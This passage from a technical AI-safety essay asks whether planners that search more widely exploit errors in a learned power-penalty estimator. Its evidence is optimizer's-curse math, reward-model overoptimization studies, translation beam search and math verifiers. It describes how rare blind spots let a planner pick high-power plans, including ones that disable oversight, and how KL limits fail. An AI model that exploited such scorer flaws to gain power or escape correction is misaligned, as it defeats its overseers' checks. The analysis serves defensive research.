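An intermediate position between the view that stronger planning defeats the penalty and the view that better estimates will keep pace is that only the relative strength of the planner and the estimator matters. Garrabrant uses the term "robustness to relative scale" for whether a design still works when some of its parts become more capable than others. Christiano has proposed keeping the overseer more capable than the agent it oversees, for instance by letting a person consult many copies of an earlier version of the agent. A power estimator is a kind of overseer, so on this view a very capable planner is acceptable if the estimator is even more capable.

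The source of the extra planning strength therefore matters. Training a larger world model could improve both the planner and the estimator. Letting a trained agent search for longer improves only the planner, unless the agent also spends more time estimating attainable utilities. In the earlier example, trying 10,000 policies for each auxiliary reward would have corrected the estimate for C.

It is harder to say how far ahead the estimator would have to be, but a modest lead in general ability might not be enough. The planner needs only one plan with a large enough underestimate, whereas the estimator has to avoid such errors on every plan the planner considers. If these errors are rare and the planner compares ten times as many plans, the errors must become about ten times rarer to keep the chance of finding one the same.

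### Accuracy on the plans the agent chooses

The reply holds only if the estimator becomes more accurate on the plans the planner selects, and a lower average error doesn't ensure this. In the experiment with exploding rewards, for example, the cautious estimate with large values of α exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem guaranteed, but it was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. Bengio and colleagues explain that the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions.

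The same could happen with a power penalty. A larger estimator trained on ordinary behaviour might only become more accurate about plans like A and B. If its training data included nothing like C, it could still give C a penalty of 2, and a planner that found C would still choose it.

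## How fast the exploited error grows with the number of plans compared

The faster the error in the chosen plan grows as a planner compares more plans, the more the estimator must improve to compensate. If the estimator's errors are ordinary noise, this error grows very slowly, and a planner can compare a million plans without much trouble. Comparing that many plans is much riskier if the estimator has blind spots.

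### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated how far the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate on average when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

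The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* reports an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

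The curse can arise even when a planner considers only one plan, if it can also do nothing. Suppose the plan's true score is −1 and the planner's estimate of it has a normal error with standard deviation 1. If the planner carries out the plan only when the estimate is positive, it will do so about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the average error for an accepted candidate of this kind, which is about 1.53.

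### The largest of n errors

The largest of n errors is roughly the level that one error in n exceeds. For normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding a high level x falls about as fast as exp(−x²/2σ²). Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

largest error ≈ σ√(2 ln n)

A slightly longer argument shows that the average of the largest error can't exceed this value. Call the largest error m. For any positive number t,

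exp(t · E[m]) ≤ E[exp(t · m)] ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2)

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's inequality. The right-hand one holds because exp(t · m) is one of the n terms exp(t · error), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term has mean exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[m] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent. If many plans are near-copies with similar errors, the expected largest error will be further below the limit.

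This growth is very slow. Doubling σ√(2 ln n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from 100 plans to 100 million. With σ = 1, the exact average of the largest error is 1.54 for ten plans and 4.86 for a million, so comparing 100,000 times as many plans makes the largest error about three times as large on average.

Other distributions have more large errors. If the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially, the largest error grows in proportion to ln n. If it falls only as a power of x, say (x/c)^(−α) for some scale c, the same calculation gives

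largest error ≈ c · n^(1/α)

The tail index α is smaller for heavier tails. With α = 2, the largest error among a million plans is about 316 times the largest among ten, instead of three times.

### How selection divides between signal and noise

A planner doesn't pick the plan with the largest error. It picks the plan with the highest score, which is partly error and partly real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split. If the true score X and the error Z are independent and normal, and the proxy score is their sum, then a plan with proxy score x̂ has an expected true score of

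E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When the true scores and the errors vary equally, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true score. This fraction stays the same however high the proxy score goes, so under these assumptions more selection always helps, as in Yudkowsky's case with normal distributions. Gao and colleagues point out that the true score eventually fell in their own best-of-n measurements, so some other kind of error must be involved there.

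*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* expresses the same split in terms of the number of candidates, n. Suppose the measured scores have standard deviation σ, a fraction h² of their variance comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normals. Then the candidate with the highest measured score has a real advantage of h²σκ over the average, and its measured advantage overstates this by (1 − h²)σκ.

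### An illustration with ordinary noise

The following example is invented, and its figures are arithmetic, not measurements. Each plan has a true power P, some other value W and an estimation error e, which are independent standard normals. P is relative to the average plan, so it can be negative. Power is useful, so the task value is P + W. The estimator reports P + e, and a negative e is an underestimate. With λ = 2, the score is

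P + W − 2(P + e) = W − P − 2e

The three parts have variances of 1, 1 and 4, so the score has a standard deviation of √6. If m is the expected maximum of n standard normals, the chosen plan has an average score of √6 · m, an average error of −(2/√6)m and an average true power of −(1/√6)m.

As n grows from ten to a million, the average error in the chosen plan goes from −1.26 to −3.97, so the planner exploits an underestimate about three times as large. But average true power falls from −0.63 to −1.99, and the true score, W − P, rises from 1.26 to 3.97. An exact estimator would have lowered average true power further, to −3.44, so the noise weakens the penalty without reversing it.

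Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the curse with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If all the distributions in this example were known, the correction would be to divide every score by three. With a million plans, the chosen plan's estimated score would then be 3.97 instead of 11.9, which would be right on average. The planner would still choose the same plan, because dividing all the scores by three leaves their order unchanged. The correction would matter if the options also included a familiar plan with a known true score of 5, which is below 11.9 but above 3.97. It would also matter if some estimates were noisier than others.

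The fall in power depends on two features of the example. One is that λ is larger than the task value of a unit of power, which is 1. With λ = 0.5, average true power would rise from 0.63 to 1.99 over the same range of n. Even an exact estimator would let it rise to about 2.2 because, as with plan E, the penalty is too small to outweigh the task value of power.

The other feature is that the error is independent of power, which is doubtful for AUP because only a plan with a large true penalty can have its penalty underestimated by a lot. Suppose P and e have a correlation of −0.8 and everything else stays the same. Average true power then rises from 0.55 to 1.74 as n goes from ten to a million, even with λ = 2. The true score rises less, from 0.37 to 1.16. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that with normal variables the true score keeps rising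 under any such correlation if the true score's variance exceeds the error's. This condition isn't necessary, since the true score rises here without it. The theorem is also about the true score as a whole, which can rise while the agent gains power.

Normally distributed errors can do more damage if their size varies from plan to plan, as in Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the standard deviation of the error depends on a candidate's true value, selection from a large enough pool picks a candidate with whichever true value has the largest standard deviation. If errors vary most for bad candidates, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random as n grows. This happened in some of the paper's simulations with at most 512 candidates, even with a scorer that ordered candidates well overall (its rank accuracy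 was 0.83). The same could happen with a power penalty if the estimator is least certain about the most powerful plans.

### The same illustration with blind spots

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 falls in a blind spot of the estimator, with P = 20 and e = −20. The estimated power of such a plan is average, so it scores W + 20. The best of a million ordinary plans scores only about 11.9, so a planner that finds a blind-spot plan will almost certainly choose it.

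| Plans compared | Average error, noise only | Average true power, noise only | Chance of finding a blind-spot plan | Average true power with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.26 | −0.63 | 0.1% | −0.61 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | −1.32 | 9.5% | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | −3.14 | −1.57 | 63% | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.97 | −1.99 | almost 100% | 20 |

The blind spots make almost no difference when the agent compares ten plans, but when it compares a million, it nearly always picks one whose true score is about −20.

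As planners compare more plans, blind spots therefore have to shrink much faster than noise. If a planner goes from ten plans to a million, the standard deviation of the noise has to fall from 1 to about 0.47 to keep the average exploited error at 1.26. To keep the chance of finding a blind-spot plan at 0.1%, such plans have to become 100,000 times rarer, from one in 10,000 to one in a billion. A moderately better estimator might be enough to halve the noise, but it is much harder to see how designers could make blind-spot plans that rare or verify that they had done so.

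If the blind spot were smaller, with P at 8 and e at −8, a blind-spot plan would score W + 8. It would usually beat the best of ten ordinary plans, which scores about 3.8, but ten plans would rarely include one. A search through a million plans would find about 100, but even the best of these would usually lose to an ordinary plan with a large favorable error. To be exploited, a blind spot therefore has to be common enough to find and large enough to outscore ordinary plans with favorable errors, and a wider search makes the second condition harder to meet.

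An estimator's average accuracy is a poor guide to either condition. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-n selection when all that is known about the reward model is its mean-squared error ε², averaged over responses from the original language model. They prove that the loss compared with a good policy can grow roughly as √(n · ε²), using rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. The same rate appears if one plan in n has an error of size b and the other estimates are exact, because then ε² = b²/n, so b = √(n · ε²). The earlier estimator, which underestimates one plan in 10,000 by 6, has a mean-squared error of only 0.0036, but √(10,000 × 0.0036) is 6. Someone who knows only the mean-squared error must therefore shrink it in proportion to 1/n to keep such errors from growing with n.

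Huang and colleagues also show that a different selection rule avoids this growth. Their algorithm favors high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one, and it limits how much it can raise any candidate's probability. For a fixed setting of that limit, its guarantee doesn't get worse as it draws more candidates. Applied to a power penalty, such a rule would choose a blind-spot plan only some of the time, but that may still be too often if a single choice can let the agent escape correction.

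Wider search can also improve results at first, then worsen them as it increasingly selects outputs that the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exactly solved example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare, bad and overrated by the proxy. The average true reward is 0.31 without selection. It rises to about 0.68 as more outputs are compared, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on one of the bad outputs. A designer who stopped testing near the peak would conclude that more search was safe.

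Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two scorers differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, the average true value of the candidate selected from n can differ by at most nδ times the range of true values. A defect in the top 0.01% therefore has little effect until n approaches 10,000, and tests on a few hundred plans can't rule it out. Even if designers checked 10,000 random plans and found none in a blind spot, they could be only 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 plans fall in one. A planner that compared a million plans could still expect to find up to about 300 of them.

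### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL limit

Designers who train a policy against a learned scorer usually limit the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, not the number of candidates. Limiting the number of candidates also limits this divergence, because best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 0.19 for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000.

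*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but a true score no better than the starting policy's. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous error.

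For example, suppose the error under the starting policy exceeds x with probability 1/x², so it exceeds one million with probability one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 in average proxy score, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.00015. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.017.

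Kwa and colleagues prove, by contrast, that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, and the true score has no upper limit, then the best policy's true score grows without limit as designers relax the KL penalty. They find the same contrast when the planner picks at random among the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true score returns to where it started if the errors are heavy-tailed, but rises indefinitely if their tails are light enough.

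Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case for true values that have a maximum. With normal errors, the selected candidate's true value approaches that maximum as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen candidate. This fall can be too slow to notice. In their simulations, the heaviest-tailed errors caused a clear decline within 512 candidates, but errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is also heavy-tailed, caused none.

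The proofs for light-tailed errors assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur with low true values, so selection drives the true value to its minimum instead of back to the average. AUP is closer to that example because its errors aren't independent of the true penalty either.

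An AUP penalty can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, however. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, no attainable utility exceeds 250, so a penalty based on one auxiliary reward can't be underestimated by more than 250. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their most extreme result. But a bound doesn't make a KL limit safe. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has its penalty underestimated by 250. With λ = 1, a policy that chooses such plans 4% of the time gains about 10 in average proxy score from the error alone. Its KL divergence is about 0.20, slightly more than that of picking the better of two random plans, which few designers would consider strong optimization.

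The available measurements suggest that reward models for text are mostly light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that one open reward model's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. The same model's scores for random sequences of tokens were harder to classify. They also used an optimization method to search directly for high-scoring sequences, but the best one scored only about 1.9 above average and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

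Light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors, and a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that affects one sequence in 100,000. A power estimator's errors could also differ considerably from a reward model's. A few plans, such as those that disable oversight, may bring far more power than all the others, and the estimator could underestimate their power by a correspondingly large amount.

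### How much search a given amount of training data supports

These formulas treat the estimator as fixed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a reward model can support if it learns from M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent normals with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from its starting policy can improve the average true reward by no more than

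σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Both parts of the minimum come from the kind of calculation that gave σ√(2 ln n). A policy with a KL divergence of K can't raise the mean of a normal variable by more than σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM. The same slow growth that limited the exploited error earlier limits the benefit of optimization here.

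Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). Less optimization wastes some of the data, and more risks exploiting the reward model's errors. For best-of-n selection, K is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow roughly in proportion to pM. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore support a search over about ten times as many candidates. The theory doesn't settle the constant of proportionality, so a designer can't use it to determine whether 300,000 comparisons are enough for a search over 1,000 candidates or 100,000.

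The extra search brings little benefit. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any n. A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and roughly 95% to 96% when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

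The fit is better evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula. A curve based on ln M without the square root did almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while curves based on √M or M did much worse. The true rewards also weren't normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. More importantly, they tested how the peak reward depends on M but not whether K should grow like ln(pM), so the claim that n can grow in proportion to the data is supported only by the theory.

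The theory also leaves out blind spots. Its proof that some dataset and proxy come within a constant factor of the limit uses a proxy equal to the average true reward of each response given all the comparisons. A planner can't exploit this proxy on average, because it already includes the correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. It gives an unfamiliar response an average score, whereas a neural network may generalize wrongly from familiar responses and give an unfamiliar one a very high score.

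Even so, the training data needed to cover blind spots also grows in proportion to n, the number of plans compared. Suppose designers train a power estimator on M plans drawn from the same source as the planner's candidates, with the correct penalty for each. If M equals n, the training data will on average contain as many examples of any rare class of plans as the planner's candidates do. About three times as much data would give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a class that the planner expects to meet once. The estimator would still have to learn from that one example, which is hard for a network that also has to fit all the others.

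Labelling plans with correct penalties is much harder than comparing them. A planner can compare a million plans by running the estimator a million times. Labelling them correctly means finding out how much of every auxiliary reward the agent could obtain after each plan, and the designers trained an estimator because they couldn't do that.

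## What wider search does to a fixed learned scorer

Measuring how far a search exploits a scorer's errors requires the true score of whatever the search selects, and collecting true scores from people is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as correct by definition. They used it to label which of two responses to the same prompt was better, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n selection with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the selected responses.

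### Best-of-n against reward models

As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original language model. The average gain in gold score then closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

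Past its peak, the gold score declines slowly as candidates are added, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. The formula then predicts a gain only about 7% below the peak at 1,500 candidates, and the gain reaches zero at about 24 million.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β shrank as the proxy grew. If β halved and α stayed the same, the peak gain would double and the KL divergence at the peak would quadruple. In the example above, the best n would rise from 150 to 24 million. A fairly small improvement in the scorer can therefore make a much wider search safe, but because the trend is logarithmic, each further improvement takes a several-fold increase in size.

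More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, even if they differ in size and amount of training data. They checked this at n = 1,000, so the result provides little evidence about errors too rare for a search of that width to find.

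Gao and colleagues attribute the early gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary noise, and the later fall mostly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. The second cause is close to a blind spot. But a single blind spot would cause a fairly sudden drop once n was large enough for the search to reach it, and these curves bend gradually, as one would expect if the proxy misjudged many kinds of response, some much rarer than others.

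The experiment probably understates how far the selected responses would fall short of what people want. The gold model is a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so the experiment can't detect errors they share. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a scorer, and that the trends might not hold for models that can.

### Wider beams in machine translation

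Machine translation researchers had encountered the same problem earlier, in a more extreme form. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the software searches for one with a high probability. It usually uses beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is the beam width.

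In older statistical systems, widening the beam typically improved translations, with diminishing returns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) found that in neural systems, quality fell once the beam passed some best width for almost every language pair tested, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

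Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search algorithm that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. They tested it on 2,169 sentences, translating from English to German. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
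|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one word at a time) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for about half the sentences. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the highest-scoring output.

This can happen because every extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1. If each word of a 30-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would score higher. An exact search would return the empty translation every time, even though ten random draws from the model would almost never include it.

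A wider search can make translations worse even when it isn't exact. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian-to-English system from 10 to 1,000. BLEU fell by more than 20 points, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence. Exact search then produced a cluster of translations between about 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length, much as we would expect from Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. Correcting the score worked better than restricting the output. On a subset of the sentences, exact search scored 27.2, and dividing each translation's log-probability by its length raised this to 36.4, close to the 37.0 from an ordinary beam search of width 10. Murray and Chiang got a similar recovery by adding a small reward for each word, which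 restored 22 points at a beam width of 1,000.

When Stahlberg and Byrne gave the exact search the length of the human translation, it reached 37.9 and beat beam search. So thorough search was mildly useful once the score's worst error was gone. But that error was easy to diagnose because anyone can see that a translation is empty, and a hidden gain in power would be less obvious.

The pattern persists in much newer language models when the search maximizes the model's own probability. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. For two models trained specifically to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than 2.

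### Verifiers in mathematical reasoning

Because a model's own probability is a crude guide to whether its answer is right, researchers train separate models, called verifiers, to judge solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They trained verifiers on 100 sampled solutions per problem, each labelled by whether it reached the correct answer. When a 6-billion-parameter verifier chose the solution, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

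Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions when there were 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 when there were 3,200. It probably helps because wrong solutions that exploit different verifier errors tend to give different answers. Plans have no short final answer to vote on, so voting would be hard to use with a power penalty.

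The fall can be much steeper on unfamiliar tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) let a small language model make up to 512 attempts at each problem and used an existing reward model to choose among them. They also trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K problems. When this network's error is large, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted the error from the reward as a measure of uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

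| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward minus uncertainty, n = 512 | Lowest uncertainty, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, wide search with the reward model lost nine-tenths of the accuracy it had reached at the best n. Ignoring the reward and picking the least unusual answer did better than any combination that Yu, Wu and Block report for that test. This reward model's highest scores were therefore misleading on unfamiliar problems.

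A verifier can also steer a search before any solution is complete. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) generated eight continuations of each partial solution at every step and used a verifier to select a fixed number to keep. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct, and compared the results with those from the same number of independent attempts.

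On GSM8K, search guided by a verifier of individual steps led by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution but trailed by about 5 with 32. On the harder MATH problems, it ended up nearly 30 points behind. With a verifier that predicts eventual success, search trailed by 23.9 points on the hardest MATH problems, and by 32.8 when the training data left out problems of that difficulty.

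Guided search solved more problems as it widened, so these deficits don't mean that wider search did harm. The number solved grew more slowly than with independent attempts, but the comparison favours independent attempts because nobody has to choose among them. A stricter test kept eight solutions throughout and generated more continuations for the verifier to choose from, which didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the success predictor, the search failed because the verifier had discarded every promising partial solution.

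Other searches keep improving over the whole range tested. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a web research method that breaks a question into smaller ones and checks each candidate answer against evidence for every part. On the BrowseComp-Plus test, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. A rival method that asked the model to combine the candidates stopped improving after 12. The result shows that a better scorer can make use of more candidates, but 16 is a narrow search, and the GSM8K verifier of 2021 was also still improving at that width.

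### Scorer quality

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the scorer matters, because its comparison changed only the scorer. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions on ten subjects, using beam widths of 1 to 4. At each step, a beam of width k generated k² candidates. One scorer was the model's own probability, and the other was a trained verifier of reasoning steps.

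| Model | Change from width 1 to 4, own probability | Change from width 1 to 4, trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The gains with the verifier are more convincing than the losses without it. For Llama, the standard error under probability scoring was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so the 5.4-point fall could be due to chance. Results also vary by verifier. In *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025), an older verifier improved on the unaided model but did much worse than a newer one.

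Dalal and colleagues explain their results with a model in which one candidate is correct and the rest are equally wrong. If the correct candidate is better by Δ and the scorer's noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the largest useful number of candidates is about

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This is where the largest error among the wrong candidates, about σ√(2 ln n), reaches Δ. The limit is 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and almost 3,000 when it is four times σ, so halving the noise in the first case would allow a search several hundred times as wide.

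The formula depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct, however many the search draws. If one candidate in ten is correct, drawing more candidates brings in more correct ones, and with normal noise the top-scoring candidate becomes more likely to be correct as n grows. The formula therefore doesn't explain the eventual falls in best-of-n experiments, where every extra draw has the same chance of being correct. Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ directly, and they didn't widen the beam enough to find the verifier's limit.

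### Sampled candidates and unrestricted search

The source of the candidates also matters. Best-of-n draws complete answers from a language model that already gives mostly sensible ones, so an absurd answer with a high score can win only if the model happens to produce it. An unrestricted search for the highest score can find such an answer even if the model would be unlikely to produce it.

A sensible policy also makes good candidates common, so a narrow search is enough to find one. Huang and colleagues prove that how often good candidates appear limits how well any selection rule can do, not just best-of-n. Suppose a good response appears once in 100 draws, and the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, any rule will lose at least 0.25 compared with always giving the good response. If the good response appears once in 16 draws, that minimum loss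 falls to 0.1. A better policy can therefore make up for a mediocre scorer, as long as the search stays close to that policy.

Searches that select at every step drift away from the original policy faster than the number of candidates they examine suggests. For example, a planner that builds a ten-step plan by taking the best of eight continuations at each step examines only 80 continuations, but its KL divergence from the original policy can reach about 12, as much as choosing the best of 460,000 complete plans. Beam widths and values of n are therefore not comparable. A narrow beam may select harder than the widest best-of-n experiments, which helps to explain why the damage appears at widths of 10 or 100 in translation but only after hundreds of candidates in best-of-n selection.

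Planning agents fall between the two kinds of search. An agent that asks a language model for a few hundred plans and scores each one is doing best-of-n. One that searches through sequences of elementary actions, with no model of what a normal plan looks like, is closer to exact search, so the translation results are the better guide to what might happen to it.

### What carries over to a power penalty

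Because the planner subtracts the penalty, underestimating a plan's power raises the plan's score, just as overrating an answer raises the answer's score here. We should therefore expect a planner that searches widely against a fixed power estimator to find underestimates if they exist. The specific thresholds, such as 400 candidates on GSM8K, don't transfer, because they depend on how common and how large the errors are.

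Errors that make a planner too cautious are much less worrying for power than for translation or mathematics. An empty translation is a complete failure, but its nearest equivalent under AUP is doing nothing, which incurs no penalty and gains the agent no power. When Yu, Li and Wang found that promising partial solutions were discarded, the verifier may have underrated those solutions or overrated their rivals. Only the overrated rivals resemble plans with an underestimated penalty, and the study doesn't separate the two cases. Some of the damage in these experiments would therefore correspond to lost usefulness rather than extra power.

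But a result as good as FineVerify's would be less reassuring for a penalized planner than it looks. These experiments all record only one true score, and a penalized planner's true score can rise while the agent gains power, as with plan E. An experiment on power penalties would have to record the true penalty of the chosen plan at each search width, separately from the plan's task performance.

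The fall would also have a different shape. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score falls without limit as the search widens. With AUP, the true score would eventually level off, because the estimated penalty can't go below zero. Once the planner has found a valuable plan with an estimated penalty of zero, underestimation can't raise that plan's score any further. The true score might level off at a plan like D, which brings a great deal of power that the estimator misses entirely, or at something much worse.

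Designers can limit the damage by finding the best search width and stopping there. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n, if the scorer's error is measured by how often it misjudges which of two responses is better. Choosing n well requires true scores, which are easy to get in mathematics because anyone can check the answer. For a power penalty, designers would need to work out the true power of the plan selected at each width. That is far less work than labelling a training set, since even a search through a million plans selects only one to examine.

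Such tests could still mislead designers if they stopped at small widths. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the familiar case, in which the true score rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, but also the opposite, in which it falls and then rises. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score flattened long before it fell far, which gave plenty of warning, but there might be no such warning of a rare blind spot.

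Yu, Wu and Block subtracted uncertainty from the reward. Designers could similarly add the estimator's uncertainty to the penalty, so that unfamiliar plans look more powerful. Yu, Wu and Block's results suggest that the weight on uncertainty would need to be high. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% by n = 512, while accuracy with uncertainty alone fell by less than one percentage point. A planner that weighted uncertainty so heavily would mostly choose familiar plans, which would be safe only if those plans were low in power.

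## Whether more capable agents exploit their scorers more

A wider search compares more plans using the same model. A more capable agent may compare no more plans than a weaker one but produce better ones, because its model is larger or better trained. Such an agent may be better at finding flaws in its scorer, but it may also be better at doing the task properly and so have less to gain from those flaws.

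Studies of reward hacking differ on which effect is larger. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what its designers wanted. The scorers in these studies are mostly test suites, hand-written rewards or reward models, and none of the scorers estimates power.

### Better models and longer searches

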